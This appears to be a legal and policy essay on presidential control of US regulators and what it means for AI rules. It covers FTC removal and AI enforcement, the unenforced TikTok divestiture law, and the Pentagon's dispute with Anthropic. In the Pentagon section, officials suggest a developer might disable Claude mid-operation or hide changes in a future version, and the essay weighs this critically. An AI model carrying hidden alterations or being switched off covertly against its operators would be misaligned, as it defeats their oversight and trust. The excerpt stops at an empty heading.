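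The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents in future cases. A new AI regulator would have no such precedent, so if Congress created one with power to sue developers or write binding rules, the president could probably fire its leaders at will.

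### Which agencies the ruling reaches

*Slaughter* directly decided only the status of FTC commissioners. But its reasoning probably covers any commission that writes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Several such commissions deal with AI:

| Agency | What it can do about AI | Removal protection before 2025 |
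|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Sue over deceptive claims and unfair practices; enforce the Take It Down Act's removal rule | Written into statute |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Investigate and sue over discriminatory hiring software | Fixed terms, no explicit clause |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Seek recalls of dangerous products, including AI toys | Written into statute |
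| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Penalize illegal robocalls that use AI voices | Fixed terms, no explicit clause |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Sue companies that mislead investors about AI | Fixed terms, no explicit clause |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Set terms for connecting data centers to the power grid | Written into statute |

Agencies have already used these powers. In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC suit alleging that its software automatically rejected older applicants. In 2024 the FCC fined a political consultant $6 million over robocalls that imitated Biden's voice, and two investment advisers paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

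The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the clearest example of how presidential control can affect AI rules. Trump fired two of its Democratic commissioners in January 2025, so until October it lacked the three members it needed to adopt new policy. It also took down its guidance on AI in hiring. In April, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group. Hiring software often causes this kind of harm because it can screen out a group unintentionally. In September, the EEOC told its staff to close most disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. Disparate impact in employment remained illegal and workers could still sue, but they lost the help of the federal investigators best placed to examine an employer's software.

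Other agencies that police AI never had this protection. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates automated driving systems. Both belong to departments run by members of the president's Cabinet. The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders' use of algorithms, lost this protection in a 2020 Supreme Court case.

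### From the power to fire to a decision about a case

The power to fire commissioners affects the decisions of the people who remain, such as which companies to sue, what settlement to accept, which old orders to reopen and what guidance to publish, though a firing does not by itself close an investigation. The FTC's AI record is a useful test of this effect because the commission has worked almost entirely without Democratic members since March 2025, more than a year before the Court ruled. Trump also extended White House review of major regulations to independent agencies in February 2025.

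In September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, the last big set of AI cases under Biden. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the sweep covered five companies, and FTC staff described three of the cases as familiar business-opportunity schemes. The fourth case was against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer," and the fifth was against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant.

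Under Trump, the FTC continued to sue companies over deceptive AI marketing. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three new suits between April 2025 and February 2026, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave. Workado had advertised its AI-writing detector as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC put the figure at 53 percent, according to the law firm Benesch. An earlier case against the founders of Click Profit, a business-opportunity company, ended in judgments of more than $20 million. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) concluded that enforcement against misleading AI claims had not softened as of August 2026.

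Those are mostly ordinary fraud cases, which presidents of either party have little reason to oppose. The Rytr decision is more revealing. One of Rytr's features generated customer reviews, and the FTC alleged in 2024 that these contained invented details and could deceive shoppers. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any such service. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and set aside those that "unduly burden AI innovation." On December 22 the commission set aside the Rytr order. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, this was its first such action under the plan.

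There is a respectable legal argument for that decision. The FTC said that the facts in its original complaint did not show a violation, and officials objected to condemning a tool merely because someone might misuse it. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and another Republican had voted against the case in 2024, losing 3–2. Ferguson made much the same argument then, so the White House did not need to change his mind.

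Even so, the firings may have decided the outcome. The December vote was 2–0. The voters were Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans and the only remaining commissioners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). If the two Democrats had still been in office and voted no, the vote would have been 2–2 and the order would have stayed in force. Trump could have broken the tie by filling the third Republican seat, but the Senate would have had to confirm his nominee, and the Democrats could have published a dissent.

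The way the order ended also made a challenge unlikely. Rytr agreed to the change, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, and a consumer would struggle to show standing over a review that the company's software might produce in the future. The order lasted about one year, rather than the 20 years usual for FTC orders. A later commission could bring a new case, but it could not easily recover the protection consumers lost in the meantime.

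According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the Rytr decision shows that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. In 2023 the commission used its unfairness power to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. That case had evidence of actual harm, so it might still meet that standard. Cases about a risky design that has not yet hurt anyone would be much harder to bring.

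Settlements are harder to interpret. Air AI and its operators agreed to an $18 million judgment but have to pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest, according to AI Law Wiki's *FTC Air AI Settlement 2026*. The small payment may not be a sign of leniency, since the FTC has long suspended judgments against defendants without money, and the settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities. A judge has to approve that settlement, whereas the commissioners themselves approve settlements made through the FTC's own administrative process, such as the one with Rytr. A favor to a company would be harder to detect in that process, particularly with no commissioners from the other party to see the file.

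The FTC has also deleted guidance, including two blog posts that Branch mentions. One warned companies not to exaggerate what their AI products can do, and the other told them to use AI fairly. Deleting them did not change the law, and the Workado case rests on the same principle as the first post. Losing the second post matters more, because companies have fewer recent cases from which to learn when unfair treatment by an algorithm breaks the law. Shortly after *Slaughter*, the FTC issued a policy statement that closely followed the president's AI agenda and suggested that federal law displaces some state AI laws.

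The Take It Down Act is more exposed to presidential control than general consumer law because only the FTC can enforce its 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent. The act does not let victims sue a platform that ignores them, or state attorneys general sue on their behalf. Before it passed, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the sharing of such images, warned that platforms close to the administration might feel safe ignoring reports. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself too. He may have been joking, but the people who enforce it answer to him. The removal rule took effect on May 19, 2026, so the enforcement record is still too short to judge.

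A simple calculation shows why a sole enforcer matters. Suppose the FTC has a 40 percent chance of penalizing a violation and a state attorney general has an independent 30 percent chance. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 58 percent.

If the FTC's chance of acting falls from 40 percent to 10 percent, the combined probability falls to 37 percent. Where only the FTC can act, as under the Take It Down Act, the probability falls all the way to 10 percent. These figures are illustrative, and real enforcers do not act independently, since states often follow federal investigations. But states can partly make up for weaker federal enforcement only where they have the authority to act.

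### Staff as a second limit

Career employees do most of an agency's work. At the FTC they investigate companies, recommend cases, negotiate settlements and argue in court, as Debevoise's *Supreme Court Clarifies Presidential Removal Authority* (2026) explains. A chairman who wants to block a strong case may have to overrule a written recommendation, and one who wants to bring a baseless case needs lawyers willing to sign it. Staff can also report misconduct to Congress or an inspector general. These limits work best when employees cannot lose their jobs for objecting or reporting misconduct.

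Civil-service law protects most agency employees. An agency generally needs a reason to fire a career employee, who can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. *Slaughter* left those protections in place, but its reasoning could threaten them. Roberts described a chain of responsibility running from the lowest officers up to the president, and the government's lawyer accepted at the hearing that the logic extends beyond agency heads. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia University law professor, told the ABA Journal that parts of the opinion were "exceptionally broad." But the Court has allowed job protections for some lower-ranking officers since the 19th century, and *Slaughter* did not overrule those cases.

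The president can also weaken the protections without winning another case. Civil-service law exempts some employees in policy-making positions, and Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule added tens of thousands of positions to that group, including some at independent agencies. Trump also fired a member of the appeals board, Cathy Harris, in 2025, and the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while she sued. Employees who claim they were fired for political reasons may now have to appeal to officials whom the president can fire.

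Staff cuts also weaken enforcement. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had begun the fiscal year with about 1,315 employees and planned to shrink to about 1,100, a reduction of 16 percent. A smaller staff finds fewer violations and has time for fewer cases. The leadership can also cite understaffing when it drops a case, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the real reason was a lack of interest.

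Agencies are meanwhile giving more work to AI. The inventory that federal agencies published in December 2024, shortly before the cuts began, listed more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as a year earlier. It counts tools rather than jobs, so it does not show how many people AI has replaced. At the FDA, for example, the government announced about 3,500 job cuts in early 2025, and in June the agency introduced Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, including scientific reviewers. Some employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. The far more capable models available by late 2026 could help a small staff read many more complaints and company documents, which would raise the chance of finding a violation.

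The larger concern for checks and balances is that automating analysis could leave fewer people to object to political interference. An analyst who thinks a superior has shelved a case for political reasons can complain in writing or testify about it later. If software prepares the analysis and a political appointee reads it, there may be no such witness. Agencies could reduce that risk by recording what a tool recommended and who overruled it, but someone outside the leadership would need access to those records.

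### Accountability, favoritism or little change

Supporters of *Slaughter* think it made regulators more democratic. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, argues that for-cause protection had created officials who could set policy and bring cases "with no meaningful check on their power." That overstates their freedom, since Congress controlled their budget and courts could review their decisions. But voters had no direct way to remove an FTC majority whose approach to AI they disliked. The Rytr decision fits the supporters' argument fairly well, because the president published a policy, the agency applied it and explained its reasons, and voters could judge the result.

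Elections are a weaker check on presidential control of agencies when voters cannot see the decision. An investigation that an agency drops may leave no public record, and few people choose a president because of how the FTC treated one chatbot company. A second-term president will not face the voters again. Gorsuch accepted the constitutional argument for presidential control but still wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing."

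He also described how favoritism might work. A company out of favor with the White House might survive an FCC investigation, but then face a hostile FTC rule and a case from another agency. As an example of regulatory pressure, he cited the FCC chairman's 2025 suggestion that broadcasters could face further action over a late-night host's remarks. In another case, the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticized Elon Musk's social network X. A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation.

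The FTC's AI cases do not show that pattern so far. Its targets have mostly been small sellers accused of fraud. Rytr, the main beneficiary of a reversal, is also a small company, and there is no sign that it had political connections. Setting aside the order against it was a policy choice that favored the AI industry's view of regulation. But companies can respond to the possibility of favoritism without proof of it. Debevoise advises businesses that influence over FTC policy may increasingly lie with the White House as well as the agency.

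MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, disagrees with the ruling but expects only a "relatively minor increase in executive power." Presidents could already fire the heads of the FDA, the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, yet those agencies enforced the law for decades. Presidents also chose the chairs of independent commissions, so policy already changed with elections. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules under Barack Obama and repealed them in Trump's first term.

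MacCarthy is largely right about an agency's general direction. Trump would have had a Republican majority at the FTC soon after taking office in 2025 without firing anyone, and Ferguson had called it the "Trump-Vance FTC" before the Court ruled. The argument is weaker for individual cases because, as MacCarthy acknowledges, a president can now remove a commissioner who is inclined to vote the "wrong" way. The comparison with the FDA also depends on custom rather than law. He says that presidents left the FDA's scientific decisions alone out of tradition, and that this administration disregards such norms. If so, the FDA's past is a weaker guide to how its leaders, or the FTC's, will behave now.

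Later presidents with different views of AI will also have this new power. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that policy will become more volatile, because each president can replace these agencies' leaders at once. A future president could install commissioners who treat risky AI designs as unfair and reopen the questions that the Rytr decision closed. That possibility gives companies some reason to keep their safety programs even under a lenient FTC, but it also makes it harder for them to know which rules will apply when a product now in development reaches the market.

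## Refusing to enforce a law, as with TikTok

The power to fire commissioners lets a president change how an agency applies the law. In January 2025, Trump went further and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce one law at all. That law required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business, or the companies that kept the app running in the United States would have to stop supporting it. Congress had passed the law by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it, but it went unenforced for a year. This refusal to enforce the law is the closest precedent for what could happen to a federal AI statute that a president dislikes.

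### From the ban to the sale

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act passed in April 2024, by 360–58 in the House and 79–18 in the Senate. Its supporters feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. From January 19, 2025, the act barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok, and hosting companies from running it, until ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture." This is a sale that the president determines will end both the foreign adversary's control of the app and its role in running it. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that binding sale agreements were in place.

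TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected that challenge 9–0 on January 17, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*.

The law worked for about 12 hours. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who now works at the AI company Anthropic, describes what happened in *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (2025). On January 19, Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, the hosting companies Oracle and Akamai cut off service, and TikTok shut itself down for American users. Trump, who would take office the next day, promised to protect companies that restored service, and Oracle and Akamai did so that evening.

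On January 20, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the act for 75 days, but Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their stores. The Justice Department wrote to them on January 30, and both companies replied in early February. They restored the app that month, only after Attorney General Pam Bondi sent each of them a stronger assurance on February 11.

Trump then extended the pause four times:

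| Date of order | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

In the last of these orders, *Executive Order 14352*, Trump (2025) also determined that a proposed joint venture would count as a qualified divestiture. The sale closed on January 22, 2026, one day before the pause ran out. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45 percent of the new company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the act treats a company as foreign-controlled.

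If the president's determination is valid, the ban stopped applying that day. By then, companies had provided services to TikTok for a year after the law took effect, although the law allowed a delay of at most 90 days. Trump's order not to penalize them for that year has no end date.

### What the attorney general promised

The public could not read Bondi's letters until July 2025, when *The New York Times* and a software engineer, Tony Tan, obtained them through freedom-of-information lawsuits. Lawfare lists ten recipients, including Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

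The letters included a promise not to sue and a statement that the companies had "committed no violation of the Act." If that were correct, a later administration would have nothing to prosecute. In several letters, including those of February 11, Bondi added that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against the recipients. That wording was meant to bind her successors even if a court later found that a recipient had broken the law.

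In *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, Bondi (2025) gave up claims over conduct through April 5. That date was more than seven weeks after she signed the letters, so she was excusing conduct that had not yet happened.

Bondi based this on the attorney general's authority over the government's lawsuits, including settling them on terms that limit what later officials can do. Attorneys general do have that authority. But a settlement usually resolves a dispute over past conduct, with each side giving something up. The February letters don't mention anything Apple or Google gave in return.

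### Prosecutorial discretion and the dispensing power

Every enforcement office lets some violations go because it cannot pursue them all, and courts rarely interfere with its priorities. Barack Obama used this discretion aggressively when he temporarily shielded from deportation some immigrants who had arrived as children. But according to Savage's *Trump Claims Sweeping Power to Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban Show*, the Obama administration said it could revoke the protection, did not claim that it made their presence lawful, and kept enforcing immigration law against others. Zachary Price, a law professor who studies non-enforcement, told Savage that Obama's delays to parts of his health care law were also milder than Trump's refusal to enforce the TikTok ban, because Trump was "nuking the whole statute instead of tweaking certain provisions."

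Under ordinary enforcement discretion, the conduct is still illegal and the next administration may prosecute it. Bondi denied both in her letters. Critics therefore say that Trump claimed a dispensing power, the power to declare in advance that someone may lawfully break a statute. English kings used this power until Parliament condemned it in 1689. The US Supreme Court rejected it in *Kendall v. United States* (1838), holding that the president's duty to see the laws faithfully executed does not imply a power to forbid their execution.

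Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department official under George W. Bush, applies *Kendall* to TikTok in Executive Functions' *Trump’s Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* (2025). He accepts that presidents have wide discretion over enforcement and that its limits are unclear. Past presidents usually justified non-enforcement by citing limited resources or more urgent cases. Trump instead said he needed time to assess the security risks and wanted to save a platform used by 170 million Americans. Goldsmith answers that Congress and President Biden had already assessed those risks when they made the law, so Trump was simply disagreeing with it.

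The administration's defense relies on the president's responsibility for national security and foreign affairs. In his first order, the White House's *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok*, Trump complained that the ban took effect one day before his inauguration, which left him no time to review the intelligence or negotiate a solution. In the letters, that complaint became a legal argument. Trump had determined that an "abrupt shutdown" would interfere with his constitutional duties, and Bondi concluded that the act was "properly read" not to infringe his core powers. On this view, the companies broke no law because the act did not apply while the president needed time.

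In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) replies that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. He accepts that a president can sometimes override a statute on foreign affairs. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the executive disregard a law on how passports should describe Jerusalem. But the Court confined that ruling to the president's exclusive power to recognize foreign states and their territory. Rozenshtein also rejects the idea that Bondi was merely interpreting the act. Courts sometimes choose a reading that avoids a constitutional conflict, but only when a statute is ambiguous. The act specified how long the president could delay the ban and on what conditions.

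The administration's critics tend to overlook that no court has decided whether the act intruded on presidential power, because the Supreme Court ruled only on free speech. Presidents of both parties have also claimed a right to disregard statutes they consider unconstitutional. But Bondi read into the act an exception that Congress had not written, rather than calling the act unconstitutional, and the 90-day limit makes that exception very hard to defend. *Trump v. Slaughter* does not support her reading either, because it rested partly on the president's duty to execute the laws.

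If her reasoning were correct, a president could set aside any of the many hundreds of statutes that touch on foreign relations or national security, Goldsmith warns in Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct*.

### What a small chance of prosecution costs

The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app because of a company's violation. Trump's orders put the number of users at about 170 million. For a hosting company whose servers reached all of them, the maximum is

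$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion.

An app store faces a smaller maximum penalty, because only the people who download or update TikTok through that store count toward it. If 20 million people did so, the maximum would be $100 billion.

The government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, under the U.S. Code's *Time for commencing proceedings* (2021). It could therefore sue until January 2030 over service provided on January 19, 2025, and until January 2031 over service provided just before the sale. The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, so a new attorney general would have about one year to sue over the earliest violations and about two years to sue over the latest.

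In the deterrence formula, the letters lowered the probability of a penalty but left its size unchanged. With a penalty this large, even a very small probability produces a large expected cost. The table uses illustrative probabilities to show the expected cost to a hosting company if a court imposed the maximum penalty, or only 1 percent of it.

| Chance that a later administration sues and wins | Expected cost at $850 billion | Expected cost at $8.5 billion |
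|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.5 billion | $425 million |
| 1% | $8.5 billion | $85 million |
| 0.1% | $850 million | $8.5 million |

Suppose the company earned $500 million from TikTok during the year. If it expected the maximum penalty, serving TikTok was worth the risk only if it thought the chance of paying was below about 1 in 1,700. If it expected 1 percent of the maximum, the threshold was about 1 in 17. The second calculation is more realistic because the act sets only a maximum, and the Constitution's ban on excessive fines would give a judge another reason to stay far below it.

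The companies also had a possible defense, entrapment by estoppel, which protects people who reasonably relied on an official's statement that their conduct was legal. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, writes that courts have sometimes accepted this defense when officials said the conduct was lawful, but have generally rejected it when officials only promised not to prosecute. That may be why the sentence about "no violation" mattered to the companies. He doubts the defense would protect them, because Trump's order states that it creates no enforceable rights and the companies had shown they understood the law by obeying it on the first day. Akamai warned investors in February 2025 that it had "no assurance" of avoiding liability.

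Even so, all the major providers served TikTok. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* suggests that the providers expected later administrations to have higher priorities than fighting large technology companies over a popular app. The essay adds that they may also have feared retaliation if they turned down the president's offer. A company that feared retaliation would accept a higher risk of prosecution than the calculation above allows.

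Rozenshtein argues that the unpaid penalties gave Trump leverage over the companies, since he could change his mind at any time. The strength of that leverage depends on whether the letters are binding. If they are, the companies are protected from him as well as from his successors. Otherwise, every recipient had a reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

### Why no court stopped it

A court can rule on a policy only if someone with standing challenges it, and the TikTok policy mostly helped the companies it directly affected. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana argued that the Biden administration was arresting too few of the immigrants it "shall" arrest under federal law. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the states lacked standing, because a party generally has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. Under the TikTok act, the attorney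 general likewise "shall" investigate possible violations and pursue those she finds. After *Texas*, that word alone probably does not give anyone the right to sue.

A plaintiff with standing would face a second obstacle in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use it had not approved, and the agency declined. The Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review such a decision, because an agency has to weigh its resources and its chances of success. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption if Congress has set guidelines for enforcement. The Court also left open whether judges could review a policy so extreme that the agency abandons its legal duties, and it made a similar reservation in *Texas*.

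The TikTok policy is about as close to that extreme as a real case is likely to come. It covered every company and every violation, and limited resources were not the reason for it. A plaintiff would still need standing to make that argument.

In March 2026, Zhaocheng Tan and another software engineer, who own shares in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful and to order the attorney general to investigate violations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, they say TikTok's survival reduced the value of their investments in its competitors. A former ByteDance employee later joined them and says he lost his job because of the sale, which he says also lowered the value of his ByteDance shares.

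The government replies that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company they own, and that the losses are speculative. If so, the competitors themselves would be more natural plaintiffs. But Google was one of the companies the letters protected, so its parent, Alphabet, had little reason to ask a court to reject them.

The government also says the case came too late. The act allows only 90 days to challenge an official action, and the government counts from Trump's order of September 25, 2025. On that count, the deadline passed about four weeks before the sale closed. The plaintiffs count from the closing, which would put them well within the limit. In July 2026, the court referred the government's motion to dismiss to the judges who will hear the full case. The case was still pending in November, ten months after the sale ended the dispute over the ban itself.

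### How an AI law would fare

Suppose Congress passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Suppose the law also overrode state laws on the subject and let only the attorney general sue. A president who disliked the law could suspend it by instructing the attorney general not to enforce it. If states or injured people could also sue, that instruction would not bind them.

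The Justice Department kept TikTok running with letters to ten companies. Even fewer companies build the most capable AI models, so a law that applied only to them would be easier to suspend. A law that covered thousands of businesses using AI, for instance in hiring, would be harder to suspend this way, because many of them would never receive an individual assurance and might keep complying out of caution.

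The size of the penalty matters even more. If the AI law copied the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53, a 5 percent chance of prosecution by a later administration would give a developer an expected cost of at most $50,000 per violation. A company that weighed only money would ignore any rule that cost more than that to follow. Silence from the Justice Department would be enough, and the president would not need to declare the company's conduct lawful or give up any claims. Bondi's letters were necessary only because the TikTok penalty was so large. Modest penalties would let a president suspend an AI law through ordinary enforcement discretion, which courts almost never review.

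An AI law would also be easier to suspend without the public noticing. Anyone with a phone could see that TikTok was still available, but people outside an AI company can't see that it has skipped a safety test. Requiring developers to publish their test results would at least reveal the lapse, as would requiring the attorney general to tell Congress whenever she decides not to enforce the law.

Whether companies obey a law without enforcement also depends on how it is written. The TikTok ban had a fixed date and needed no further regulations, so companies obeyed it on the first day without government action. Many technology laws instead tell an agency to write detailed rules first. A president can delay such a law by keeping the agency from writing the rules, which leaves companies with nothing specific to obey. A court can sometimes order an agency to write overdue rules, but that usually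 takes years.

The foreign-affairs argument would fit some AI laws better than others. A president could apply Bondi's reasoning, with little change, to a testing requirement by saying that it slows American companies in their competition with China. The argument would be much less plausible for a law on how chatbots interact with children. A president would hardly need the argument for export controls on AI chips, because the executive can already license sales that the rules would otherwise prohibit.

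Later enforcement may also be less effective for AI. If a new administration had revived the TikTok ban in 2029, app stores could have removed the app within hours. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can copy them, and no court can recall the copies. A later penalty might still deter the next release.

### Whether TikTok was a special case

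The main objection to using TikTok as a precedent is that a sale was being negotiated. The act was meant to force ByteDance to sell, and ByteDance did sell. An immediate ban would have cut off 170 million users while the US and Chinese governments were still talking, and the pause ended once the deal closed. On this view, Trump delayed enforcing the law to achieve its purpose. TikTok was also unusually popular, and few AI safety rules would shut down a service that half the country uses.

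This objection is reasonable, and the outcome makes TikTok weaker evidence that a president would leave a statute unenforced forever. But Congress had expected negotiations and set a time limit for them. In December 2024, Trump asked the Supreme Court to postpone the deadline so he could negotiate, and the justices did not. Some Democrats in Congress then sought his support for a bill that would have lawfully delayed it. According to Executive Functions, the administration showed no interest.

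Non-enforcement may even have slowed the sale. Rozenshtein argued in June 2025 that China had little reason to approve a sale while it believed Trump would never apply the ban. Trump did not announce a framework agreement until September, eight months after the original deadline.

It is also unclear whether the deal did what Congress wanted. The act bars the new company from any cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm that recommends videos. Under the deal, the new company retrains that algorithm on American data, while a business controlled by ByteDance still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing, according to ABC 17 News. The plaintiffs in the Washington case allege that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and that Trump turned down a bid worth $6 billion more because the bidders had not supported him financially. No court has ruled on either allegation. In July 2026, after the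 deal, government lawyers concluded that a separate ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

Bondi's legal argument would also apply if no sale were being negotiated, because it depended on the president's judgment that the law interfered with his duties. Goldsmith expects a future Democratic president to cite the precedent against laws that Republicans value.

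Even a temporary suspension of an AI law could outlast the decisions the law was meant to control. The TikTok pause lasted a year, but OpenAI released both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within a few months in 2026. A testing law suspended for a year could fail to cover several generations of models.

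## Government pressure on individual AI companies

The Justice Department's TikTok letters let companies ignore a law, but the Trump administration has also used contracts, national-security powers and negotiated commitments to press AI companies to accept conditions that no law imposes. The most serious dispute began in February 2026, when the Pentagon moved to shut Anthropic out of defense work after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of the company under a different statute.

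### Dealing with companies one at a time

An agency that regulates through a published rule usually has to propose the rule, consider public comments and explain the final version. The same rule then applies to every company it covers, and those companies can challenge it in court.

An administration can deal with each AI company separately instead of writing rules for the whole industry. It can put conditions in a contract, exclude a supplier on security grounds, require a company to get an export license, or offer it something it wants in return for a promise. These methods are faster than rulemaking and can be tailored to a particular model or threat. But officials often negotiate in private, and outsiders have no common rule for comparing how two companies were treated.

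The chipmaker Nvidia struck one such bargain. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 AI chip to China. In August, Trump announced that sales could resume if Nvidia gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the payment could be challenged in court, but Nvidia, the natural plaintiff, had agreed to pay.

As with the TikTok letters, a company that gets a good deal from the government has no reason to sue, and its competitors may know too little about the deal to challenge it. Courts are therefore more likely to review harsh treatment than lenient treatment.

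### The Pentagon's terms

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

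Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a human decision.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the military does. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services,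 so on paper the demand applied to all suppliers.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier to protect its systems from sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both essential and a danger to national security.

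Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

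Several agencies with no military role, including the Treasury and the federal personnel office, stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. The company estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The government's security case

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

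Explaining what he meant by an approval role, Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander may not have time for that call. Joel Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief that supported the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues more broadly that the military faces uncertainty whenever a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

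Those are good reasons to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But the same reasons are weaker evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Anthropic showed, and no one disputed, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, or see what the military asks the model to do. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before they use it.

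The government then stopped relying on the danger of a shutdown mid-operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. This concern is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other developer's model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on distrust of the company. That lack of trust is also why some people want outside auditors whom both sides could believe.

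### The California ruling

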